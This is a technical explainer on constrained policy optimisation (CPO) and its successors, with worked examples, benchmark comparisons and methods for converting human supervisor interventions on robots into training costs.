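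The possible excess over the limit still shrinks to zero as the trust region shrinks. The bound measures this excess from the limit rather than from the previous policy's cost, so small excesses cannot add up over many updates. Primal-dual methods have no such bound on the policies they produce during training. But at the settings Achiam and colleagues use, the theorem is too weak to support their claim that every policy during training is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints. If CPO stays close to its limits, it does so because typical errors are far smaller than the worst case, and only experiments can show whether they are.

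The bound also assumes exact averages, so it leaves out any error from estimating costs and advantages from a finite number of episodes, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. The worst-case excess remains even when every estimate is exact, so Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) overstate the result when they write in *Embedding Safety into RL* that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples. The bound applies only when some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, and none did in the delivery robot's first four updates.

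A matching bound limits how much return an update can lose, with the reward advantage in place of the cost advantage. Its proof compares the new policy with the current one, which satisfies the constraints only if it is already within the limit. An update to a policy that starts over the limit may therefore lose more return than the bound states.

All of these bounds get looser as tasks get longer. To keep the worst-case excess the same as $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\delta$ has to shrink with the fourth power of $1-\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ goes from 0.99 to 0.995, $\delta$ must be 16 times smaller. The bound becomes useless for costs averaged over an endless run without discounting. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) replaces it with one that depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades.

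### The practical algorithm

For a neural network even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly, so CPO solves a simpler one. Write $x$ for the change in the parameters, $g$ for the gradient of the reward objective, $b$ for the gradient of the predicted cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess, which is negative when the policy is within its limit. Over a small step, reward and cost are nearly linear in $x$. The KL divergence is zero at $x = 0$ and cannot be lower, so it has no linear part there and is nearly quadratic. The simpler problem is

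$$\max_x\; g^T x \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^T x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 x^T H x \le \delta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $H$ measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. The more a parameter affects behaviour, the less it can move.

The dual of this problem has one multiplier for each constraint, so with a single cost limit CPO has to find two numbers instead of thousands. If $\lambda$ is the price of cost, as before, and $\mu$ the multiplier for the trust region, the best step is

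$$x = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}(g - \lambda b).$$

With a single cost limit there is also a formula for the multipliers. Write $\langle u, v\rangle$ for the product $u^T H^{-1} v$ of any two vectors. When the step uses up both the cost limit and the trust region,

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\langle g,g\rangle - \langle g,b\rangle^2/\langle b,b\rangle}{2\delta - c^2/\langle b,b\rangle}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle g,b\rangle + \mu c}{\langle b,b\rangle}.$$

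If $\lambda$ comes out negative, or if the whole trust region lies within the cost limit, $\lambda$ is set to zero and CPO takes the ordinary TRPO step. Everything in the formula comes from the current batch of data. Achiam and colleagues write $\nu$ for the multiplier on the cost constraint, which is $\lambda$ here, and use $\lambda$ for the other multiplier. Their appendix omits the factor ½ from the trust region, so its formula has $\delta$ where this one has $2\delta$.

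Computing $H^{-1}$ directly would be impractical. The network for the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments has roughly 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries, and that number grows with the square of the number of parameters. CPO needs only the products $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, which it approximates with the conjugate gradient method. This method solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by vectors, without inverting $H$.

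Because of these approximations, the proposed step may violate the original constraints. A backtracking line search checks the predicted cost and the KL divergence at the proposed parameters and shortens the step until both are acceptable. This check uses the same data as the step, so it can catch errors from treating the cost as linear, but not errors from unrepresentative episodes or a shift in the states visited. In the crossing example, the line search would compare 0.346, not 0.370, with the limit.

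### One update with two parameters

A policy with two parameters can show every kind of step. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$, so the trust region is a disc of radius 0.2. Let $g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = (1, 0)$, so increasing either parameter raises the reward, but only the first affects the cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.12, 0.16)$, which goes in the direction of $g$ to the edge of the disc.

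| Excess $c$ before the step | Step | Price $\lambda$ | Predicted excess after | Predicted reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | −0.03 | +0.200 |
| −0.06 | (0.06, 0.191) | 0.35 | 0 | +0.189 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 1.06 | 0 | +0.079 |
| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | none | 0.1 | −0.120 |

In the first row, the policy's cost is 0.15 below the limit, and the unconstrained step raises it by only 0.12. The limit therefore doesn't change the step, and its Lagrange multiplier is zero.

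If the policy is only 0.06 below the limit, the unconstrained step would exceed the limit by 0.06. CPO stops the first parameter at 0.06 and uses the rest of the disc to move further in the second, which raises reward without affecting the constraint, so it loses only about 6% of the predicted gain. Shortening the whole step until it met the limit would give $(0.06, 0.08)$ and lose half the gain.

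When the policy starts 0.1 over the limit, the first parameter must fall by 0.1, although that lowers the reward. The disc still leaves room to raise the second parameter by 0.173, so the update returns the policy to the limit and increases its reward overall. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier has tripled because loosening the limit by a given amount would now gain more reward.

An excess of 0.3 is too large. Getting back to the limit would require moving the first parameter by −0.3, and the disc extends only to −0.2. Since no allowed step exists, there is no price to compute either, and CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

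$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^T H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Here the recovery step is $(-0.2, 0)$, which reduces reward by 0.12 and leaves a predicted excess of 0.1. If that prediction is right and the gradients have not changed much, the next update is the one in the third row. The switch to recovery is less abrupt than it looks, because as the excess rises towards 0.2, the constraint's multiplier grows without limit and the ordinary step turns towards $(-0.2, 0)$.

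These steps depend on an accurate estimate of $b$. If CPO overestimated the cost gradient as $(2, 0)$, it would correct an excess of 0.1 by moving the first parameter by −0.05, and the policy would stay 0.05 over the limit. Achiam and colleagues ran into this problem with their larger robots. The estimated gradient was much too large and CPO took unsafe steps, so for costs they had to lower the setting in their advantage estimator that controls how much weight it gives to outcomes observed many time steps later. They used 0.5 for costs and 0.95 for rewards.

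The line search is also less useful once the policy is over the limit. In the linear approximation, half of the step $(-0.1, 0.173)$ removes only half of the excess, so shortening the step cannot bring the cost within the limit. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, argue that CPO's approximations often produce updates that need recovery or backtracking, which wastes the data collected for them.

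### Charging for danger in advance

Achiam and colleagues expected these errors to push costs over the limit at times, so they built in a safety margin called cost shaping. CPO constrains a larger cost,

$$C^+(s,a,s') = C(s,a,s') + \Delta(s,a,s'),$$

where $\Delta$ is never negative. A policy that keeps the expected total of $C^+$ within $d$ must also keep the expected total of $C$ within it.

In the experiments, $\Delta$ was a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, within 20 steps for the four-legged and humanoid robots and 5 for a simple point-shaped one. The network was trained further on new data at each iteration. A robot running towards the edge of the safe strip with an estimated 30% chance of crossing it in that time would incur a cost of 0.3 at that step, while still inside the strip. This also makes learning easier when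 costs are rare. Without the prediction, a batch in which the robot never leaves the strip has no costs, so the estimated gradient $b$ contains no information about how to stay inside.

But the limit then applies to actual and predicted costs combined, so a limit of 10 is hard to interpret. If the network predicted a crossing perfectly, it would add a cost of 1 at each of the 20 steps before the crossing, so a single crossing could exceed the limit. On one task, Achiam and colleagues multiplied the prediction by 0.01, which made the margin much smaller. They left the prediction out of the task with 15-step episodes, where a warning has little time to help.

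### What later methods change

Most of CPO's successors keep the cost limit and the idea of small steps but compute the step differently. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) introduced PCPO to avoid the separate recovery step. PCPO first takes the full TRPO step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the two-parameter example, the second move starts from $(0.12, 0.16)$ and changes only the first parameter, by as much as the limit requires.

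The trust region applies only to the reward step, so the projection can move the policy outside it. With an excess of 0.3, PCPO moves by $(-0.3, 0.16)$, a distance of 0.34, although the trust region's radius is 0.2. It returns to the limit in one update if the linear prediction holds over that distance. Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as CPO's for policies that start within the limit, but their bound for policies that start over it has an extra term that grows with the excess. In this example, the allowed error is 1.8 times larger for the same $\epsilon_C$. CPO's recovery step stays within the trust region, where its predictions are more reliable, but may need several updates to return to the limit.

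Milosevic and colleagues are more concerned with what happens just below the limit. CPO's cost constraint has no effect until a step would cross the limit, and then CPO aims exactly at the limit using noisy estimates, so it is easy to overshoot. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the shape of the trust region instead. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, which grows as the predicted cost approaches the limit and is infinite beyond it. If $m$ is the current margin below the limit, the barrier they use replaces $H$ in the practical algorithm with

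$$H + \frac{\beta}{m}\,b\,b^T,$$

where $\beta$ sets its strength. The smaller the margin, the more of the trust region a change in cost uses up. With $\beta = 1$, their recommended value, and a margin of 0.06, the step in the example is $(0.008, 0.197)$. It uses about a seventh of the remaining margin and moves almost parallel to the boundary. As $\beta$ goes to zero, C-TRPO turns into CPO.

| Excess $c$ | CPO | PCPO | C-TRPO |
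|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | (0.06, 0.191) | (0.06, 0.16) | (0.008, 0.197) |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | (−0.1, 0.16) | (−0.2, 0) |
| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.3, 0.16) | (−0.2, 0) |

C-TRPO would never break the limit if it started within it and could compute the barrier exactly. Computing the barrier exactly requires the new policy's true cost, so the practical version predicts that cost much as CPO does and can still cross the limit. When it does, it ignores reward and reduces cost, as CPO does in recovery, but continues until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit (80% in the C-TRPO experiments). Without this lower threshold, a policy that starts over the limit can get stuck at the boundary.

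A barrier is undefined for a policy that is already over the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces it with a penalty that is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly, so the same objective works whether the policy is under or over the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) takes a weighted average of the reward step and the cost-reducing step. Its theorem guarantees an increase in reward if the two directions are at most 90 degrees apart. In the two-parameter example they are about 127 degrees apart, so the theorem would not apply.

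Other successors avoid the matrix $H$ altogether. Zhang and colleagues first find the best new policy without asking whether the network can represent it. It has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\right),$$

with the same two multipliers as CPO. For the coin-tossing delivery robot with a price of 12 and $\mu = 1$, it gives the short route a probability of about 36%. Their method, FOCOPS, then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ with ordinary gradient steps, and skips any state in which the policy has already moved too far. It needs neither the quadratic approximation nor conjugate gradients. But finding the correct multipliers is too expensive in large problems, so FOCOPS keeps $\mu$ fixed and adjusts $\lambda$ a little after each batch, as primal-dual methods do. The price again depends on the costs of earlier policies, which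 CPO had avoided.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also use a learned multiplier and try to correct its delay. When the policy is over the limit, their method raises the price immediately by

$$\alpha\,\frac{c}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove. The division by $\|b\|^2$ takes account of how steeply cost changes with the parameters. Where cost changes slowly, the policy has to move further to get back to the limit, so the correction should be stronger. With an excess of 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, the price rises by 0.1 if the gradient has length 1, and by 0.4 if it has length 0.5. The extra term disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

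Tangri and Calliess keep CPO's trust region but change the quantity that it limits. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold $\ell$. If that probability must be at most $\varepsilon$, and the total has mean $m_C$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it is enough to require

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - m_C)^2, \qquad m_C \le \ell.$$

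This follows from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. To compute the variance step by step, Canary adds the cost accumulated so far to the state. Recovery has two stages. If no policy in the trust region has a predicted mean within $\ell$, Canary reduces the mean. If only the variance condition is out of reach, Canary gets as close to meeting it as it can while keeping the predicted mean within $\ell$.

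Covering every distribution requires a lot of caution. Suppose an operator wants 95% of episodes to have at most 5 interventions, and the number of interventions has a standard deviation of 1. Canary then requires the mean to be about 4.4 standard deviations below 5, or roughly 0.6 interventions per episode.

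## How closely cost limits are kept in experiments

The two best-known sets of experiments with CPO gave conflicting results on how closely it keeps to a cost limit. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held costs near their limits while a learned multiplier let them spike. Two years later, in the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found nearly the opposite. Both teams used programmed costs, as later benchmarks have, so their results show how well an algorithm keeps to a limit but not whether interventions make a good cost.

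### Circle and Gather

In the Circle task, the circle has a radius of 10 or 15, but the safe strip extends only 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre. A robot that stays inside the strip cannot complete the circle, and its best path is two straight segments. In Gather, the task with apples and bombs, each apple earns a reward of 10. The point-shaped robot starts each episode with two apples and eight bombs on the map. The four-legged ant robot starts with eight of each and loses 10 units of reward if it falls over. A simple humanoid attempted only the Circle task.

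| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Episodes per update (approx.) | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 200 | 10 |

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual baseline that used the same trust region and line search and differed only in how it set the multiplier. They also ran TRPO with no cost limit and confirmed that the best unconstrained behaviour would break the limits.

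CPO brought the cost close to the limit on all five tasks and kept it there, almost exactly at the limit for the point robot. The baseline usually ended within the limit but often went too far over or under it during training. It failed most clearly in Ant-Circle, where the cost stayed acceptable for about 350 updates, until the ant learned to run. A running ant leaves the strip easily, so the penalty needed to hold it back rose faster than the multiplier could, and the cost spiked.

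Starting with a high multiplier does not solve this. When Achiam and colleagues initially set it to 1,000 in the point robot's tasks, the baseline kept within the limit but earned much less return. With the ant, they argue, the multiplier could fall again before the robot learns to run, and the spike would still occur. The baseline might have done better with more tuning, since they tried only two step sizes for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the results for 0.01, which worked better.

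Fixed penalties were even more fragile. Achiam and colleagues trained agents using TRPO with a penalty of 1, 5 or 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, the ant trained with a penalty of 1 collected reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn reward.

Most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which is the true cost plus the predicted danger, so when a curve is at the limit, the true cost is below the limit. In a separate test, Achiam and colleagues plotted the true cost with and without the prediction. CPO stayed closer to the limit with the prediction, but came near the limit even without it.

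Point-Gather is the exception, and its result is the most relevant to interventions. CPO had no danger prediction there and had to limit a rare event directly. It met the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode almost exactly, but each update used about 3,300 episodes, and few human supervisors could watch that many for a single update.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym has 18 environments with cost limits, which combine three robots (a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two levels of clutter. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard area or touching a fragile vase. The simulator rearranges the map for every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an undiscounted cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode and trained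 each method three times in each environment.

Each method's scores are relative to those of PPO trained with no limit. In the table, excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
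| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO, learned multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, learned multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the learned multipliers removed 97% or more. The multipliers also reduced return much more, but CPO earned some of its higher return by breaking the limit, so the higher return doesn't count in its favour. Ray and colleagues rank any policy over the limit below every policy within it.

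None of the constrained methods worked well on the Doggo robot, although it learned the tasks well without a cost limit. CPO's excess cost was slightly larger than that of PPO trained with no limit. The methods with learned multipliers kept Doggo's cost close to the limit, but it barely attempted the tasks, with returns of 0.00 and 0.05.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts the earlier one. They attribute CPO's failure to its approximation errors and infer that the new environments are harder. They also left out the danger prediction, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because CPO had come close to its limits without it in 2017. Their batches were smaller too, with 30 episodes for the point or the car against 200 for the ant in 2017, so CPO had a noisier estimate of how far over the limit it was.

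The learned multipliers may have coped with the same approximations because they accumulate. Suppose that every update raises the true cost by 2 more than CPO predicts. CPO measures the excess of 2 and computes an update to remove it, but the true cost is again 2 higher than predicted, so the policy stays 2 over the limit. A learned multiplier keeps rising as long as any excess remains, whatever the cause. Its dependence on past costs, which made it slow in Ant-Circle, would help it correct a persistent error.

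OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The methods in the table can't do that. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind, which learn only from fresh experience, must keep having unsafe events to learn about them. Even the methods with learned multipliers incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during training. If the cost were an intervention, the supervisor would have to keep intervening throughout training.

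### Benchmarks since 2023

The scores from 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, because both the tasks and the implementations have changed. Many later researchers use the benchmark from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It includes navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, and running tasks in which a robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Researchers often take the older algorithms from OmniSafe, a shared code library, and a cost limit of 25 is still common. CPO remains a common baseline, for example in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

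The advantage of learned multipliers is not consistent across experiments. In tests for *SteinGate* (2026), PPO and TRPO with learned multipliers stayed above the cost limit for long periods, and PCPO, the projection-based successor to CPO, also exceeded it. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that its method performs about as well as both CPO and PPO with a learned multiplier on three tasks.

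Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in code. The same paper criticises several of OmniSafe's multiplier methods for relying on heavily tuned tricks with no theoretical support. One such trick is scaling the objective by the multiplier, which the paper leaves out of its own experiments. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) shows how much settings can matter. Its baseline combined a learned multiplier with SAC, a standard algorithm that also learns from stored experience. When the policy's learning rate was raised from 0.000005 to 0.0003, the return on one navigation task fell to about zero. The return also collapsed when predicted costs had no floor of zero, because the predictions drifted to about −800 while the true values lay between 0 and 100. A poor score for a learned multiplier may therefore reflect one implementation more than the method.

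Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran one of the broader recent comparisons. They built eight tasks with three levels of difficulty and tested seven methods, including a fixed penalty, a learned multiplier, PID control and FOCOPS, but not CPO. Each method had 500 million steps of training and normally ten runs per task, and counted as safe if its final policy averaged a cost below 25 over 128 episodes. No method came out ahead across the tasks. When the robots had to learn from camera images instead of position and distance readings, learning a safe policy remained largely unsolved. Tomilin and colleagues also found that their margins of error shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so the three runs per environment in Safety Gym were few. (Its averages over 18 environments are firmer than its results for any one of them.)

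The best results for staying within a cost limit come from papers that introduce a new method and test it against older ones, such as *SGPC* (2026). The table shows average return, with average cost in brackets, at a cost limit of 15. TD3, like SAC, learns partly from stored experience.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, learned multiplier | 1,525 (43.8) | 1,124 (7.3) | 1,871 (17.6) | 23.9 (15.8) |
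| SAC, PID multiplier | 2,829 (5.4) | 451 (32.6) | 968 (12.9) | 15.0 (8.7) |
| SAC, SGPC | 2,760 (0.1) | 1,138 (3.3) | 2,790 (1.8) | 19.4 (4.1) |

On the three running tasks, SGPC used very little of its cost allowance. The ant's return was only 2% lower than with PID control, and the other two robots' returns were higher than with either alternative. Staying under a speed limit apparently doesn't have to conflict much with earning reward on these tasks. The conflict is greater in navigation, because the shortest way to a goal often leads through a hazard. On PointGoal1, SGPC's return was 19% below that of TD3 with a learned multiplier, though TD3 slightly exceeded the cost limit.

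*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise reports returns at least as high as those of OmniSafe's baselines on running and navigation tasks, with expected cost always below 25. But for the main comparison, the experimenters trained with cost budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, and for each task chose the best-performing budget that reliably kept cost below 25. An operator who copied this procedure would need up to four training runs, each causing its own interventions.

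No method has been firmly shown to keep cost limits best. SGPC and SteinGate have the strongest recent results on Safety-Gymnasium, but those results come from the papers that introduced the methods, and the CRAX comparison did not include either one.

### What an average conceals

All of these benchmarks evaluate a policy by its average cost. Suppose one robot needs a single intervention in every tenth episode, while another needs none in 999 episodes and 100 in the thousandth. Both average 0.1 interventions per episode, so any limit on expected cost that allows one also allows the other.

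| | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average interventions per episode | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 3.16 |
| Episodes with any intervention | 10% | 0.1% |
| Episodes with more than 5 | 0% | 0.1% |
| Average over the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 10 |

The erratic robot is also hard to detect. In 97% of 30-episode batches, it would need no intervention, and CPO's cost estimate would be well within the limit.

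An operator can instead limit the tail of the distribution, for example by capping the probability that an episode's total exceeds a threshold. This cap doesn't limit how far over the threshold the total can go. If at most 2% of episodes may have more than 5 interventions, the erratic robot passes easily, and it would still pass if its bad episode had 1,000 interventions.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does count the size of bad outcomes. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

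$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X > q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $X$ is an episode's total cost and $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the level that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. (When many episodes tie at that level, the average includes just enough of them to make up the fraction.) With $\alpha$ at 1%, the steady robot scores 1 and the erratic one 10. The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal. At 12.5%, both score 0.8, because the worst eighth of episodes already contains every intervention either robot needs.

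### Trust regions for the tail

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, put a CVaR limit into CPO's update. Estimating the worst episodes directly takes many samples, so they assume that total cost follows a normal distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma.$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. At 12.5%, the value Kim and Oh used, the formula gives about $\mu + 1.65\sigma$. TRC predicts the mean cost of a new policy as CPO does, and predicts the mean squared cost in a similar way to obtain $\sigma$. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, TRC ignores reward and reduces CVaR.

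Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's goal task with a limit of 0.025 per step. They gave CPO three different limits and reported the best result. CPO averaged between 0.011 and 0.021 hazard violations per step on the three robots, but its estimated CVaR was between 0.041 and 0.058. TRC kept CVaR between 0.016 and 0.019. TRC also scored higher than CPO on a measure that divides reward by one plus the number of violations, with 12.9 against 8.3 for the point, 15.6 against 12.9 for the car and 11.1 against 6.0 for Doggo.

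CPO's averages look better here than in Ray and colleagues' experiments, possibly because Kim and Oh trained with a cost that rises smoothly as the robot nears a hazard. This gives early warning, much as the danger prediction did in 2017. They also made Doggo's task easier by first training its leg movements separately.

Policies trained in simulation were then run on a real Jackal, a small wheeled robot, without further training. In ten episodes each, CPO's policy hit an obstacle four times and TRC's never did. TRC also earned more reward, 12.5 against 3.2. Another CVaR method, WCSAC, had no collisions either, but its reward was −0.6, so it avoided obstacles without making useful progress. With so few episodes, a difference in collisions as large as that between CPO and TRC would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two were equally likely to crash. CPO's violation rate on the real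 robot was 0.276 per step, more than ten times the highest limit it had trained with, so keeping within a limit in simulation did little to ensure that it would do so on the real robot.

The normal distribution describes rare, severe failures poorly. For the erratic robot, Kim and Oh's formula puts the average cost of the worst 12.5% of episodes at 5.3, when it is actually 0.8. For the worst 0.1%, it gives about 11, when the actual average is 100. Tangri and Calliess measured the same problem in two simulated tasks. The cost threshold was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in the first and 5.0 in the second, so a normal distribution would predict almost no violations. Violations were about 2 million times as frequent as predicted in the first task and 30,000 times as frequent in the second.

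Canary, their own method, doesn't need this assumption, because it relies on Cantelli's inequality. For a threshold $\ell$ above the mean, the inequality states that

$$P(X \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

For a threshold of 5 interventions, the bound is 0.4% for the steady robot and 29% for the erratic one. Canary would therefore reject the erratic robot under a 2% limit, even though its true probability is only 0.1%. The caution is useful here because the erratic robot would have passed the plain probability limit.

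Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks, with 30 training runs each and a limit of 2% on the probability of exceeding the threshold. In EcoAnt, an ant runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, an agent navigates among hazards, and in IcyLake, it walks across a small grid with icy squares. They gave CPO a cost of 1 for each episode over the threshold and limited its expected value to 0.02. CVaR-CPO is a trust region method with a CVaR limit that does not assume a normal distribution. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

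| Task | Method | Episodes over threshold | Runs within the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

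Canary stayed within the cost limit most reliably overall, but its return was 33% to 70% of CPO's. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was as reliable and had a higher return. PPO with no cost limit had a return of 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal, so strictly limiting the tail of the cost distribution reduced return by more than 90% on those tasks.

Canary's margin of safety comes mostly from Cantelli's inequality. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run fully met the Cantelli condition, but nearly all met the 2% limit that the condition replaces. If better optimisation had made those policies meet the condition, they would have been even more cautious.

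Canary has another advantage when the permitted probability is small, because it estimates a mean and a variance from every episode that has any cost. CPO with the 0-or-1 cost learns only from the few episodes over the threshold, and a CVaR method only from the worst few. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative error in Canary's estimates depends on how common episodes with any cost are, not on how strict the limit is. If 10% of episodes involve an intervention and the limit is 2%, the relative variance of Canary's estimates should be roughly a fifth of that of a CVaR method. The advantage shrinks as training succeeds, because interventions become rare and few episodes have any cost to learn from.

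## Turning an intervention into a cost

CPO needs a cost for every step. A simulator can assign one whenever a robot hits something, but a supervised run leaves only a record of who was in control, what the policy proposed and what the supervisor did instead. The operator has to decide which action an intervention's cost applies to, at which steps, and how large it is. These choices can determine whether the policy learns the task.

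### Which action to charge

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor no longer stops it at the crossing, but takes the controls and makes it wait. The supervisor does this 70% of the time when the robot proposes to rush and 10% of the time when it proposes to wait. Over 100 crossings, with 50 proposals of each kind, the same record supports opposite conclusions:

| Action | Takeovers per proposal | Takeovers per execution |
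|---|---|---|
| Rush | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Wait | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |

If the operator assigns the cost to the executed action, waiting looks risky and rushing looks perfectly safe, because the supervisor has turned every rejected rush into a wait. The robot would then learn to rush, so the operator has to assign the cost to the proposed action instead. The executed action still matters for predicting the next state, since it is the one that moved the robot. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), Li and colleagues' method for learning to drive, fits its estimate of driving quality to the executed action and assigns the cost to the proposed one.

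### Once per takeover or at every step

HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of a takeover. In its predecessor, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), Peng and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every supervised step. This suits their supervisor, a program that judges each proposed action separately. A person usually keeps driving for a while even if the policy starts proposing sensible actions, so assigning a cost to every step would partly measure how slowly the person hands back control.

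If the cost is applied only once per intervention, a takeover lasting the rest of the run is penalized no more than one lasting a second. An operator who wants to reduce labour should also track the number of supervised steps, which robot systems can record easily. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a foot pedal switches control between a person and a robot hand, and its position labels every step as supervised or not.

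HACO and EGPO use a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 0.995 in the CPO experiments, so the cost of late takeovers shrinks faster. Their runs last up to 1,000 and 1,500 steps, but a takeover at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a takeover, and one at step 500 as 0.007. A policy could need ten takeovers after step 500 of every run and still meet a discounted limit of 0.1. An operator who minds late takeovers as much as early ones should limit the undiscounted count.

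Discounting does less harm in HACO, which has no cost limit and trains on states from every part of a run. A takeover at step 500 still has a weight of 0.82 in the cost estimate for step 480. Discounting in HACO mainly determines how far in advance a possible takeover affects the policy's actions.

### A constant or a graded cost

The simplest cost is 1 for every intervention. Li and colleagues avoid it because people react late. By the time a driver grabs the wheel, the policy may already be steering out of trouble, and a constant cost would then penalise a correct action. HACO instead compares the directions of the two actions:

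$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{T} a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|},$$

where $a_n$ is the policy's proposed action and $a_h$ the human's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the cost runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. If an action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, accelerating straight ahead when the human brakes costs 2, and braking when the human brakes costs nothing.

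The choice made a large difference in Li and colleagues' experiments. With a constant cost of 1, the car learned to stay where it started and did not move at all in testing. They ran this version only once, so the result could partly be bad luck.

The cosine cost ignores the size of an action, so a policy that touches the brake when the human brakes as hard as possible has a cost of zero. It also assumes that the human's action is better. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as judged by a reference model of each task. In the rest, a cost based on disagreement would have penalised a robot action that was at least as good. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, also treats interventions as mixed in quality.

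### Supervisors who react late

In principle, the cost advantage can be used to trace a late takeover to the mistake that caused it. If a robot leaves its path at step 10 and the supervisor always takes over at step 40, whatever the robot does in between, the expected discounted cost rises by about 0.74 at step 10. The actions in between don't affect the takeover, so their cost advantage is zero.

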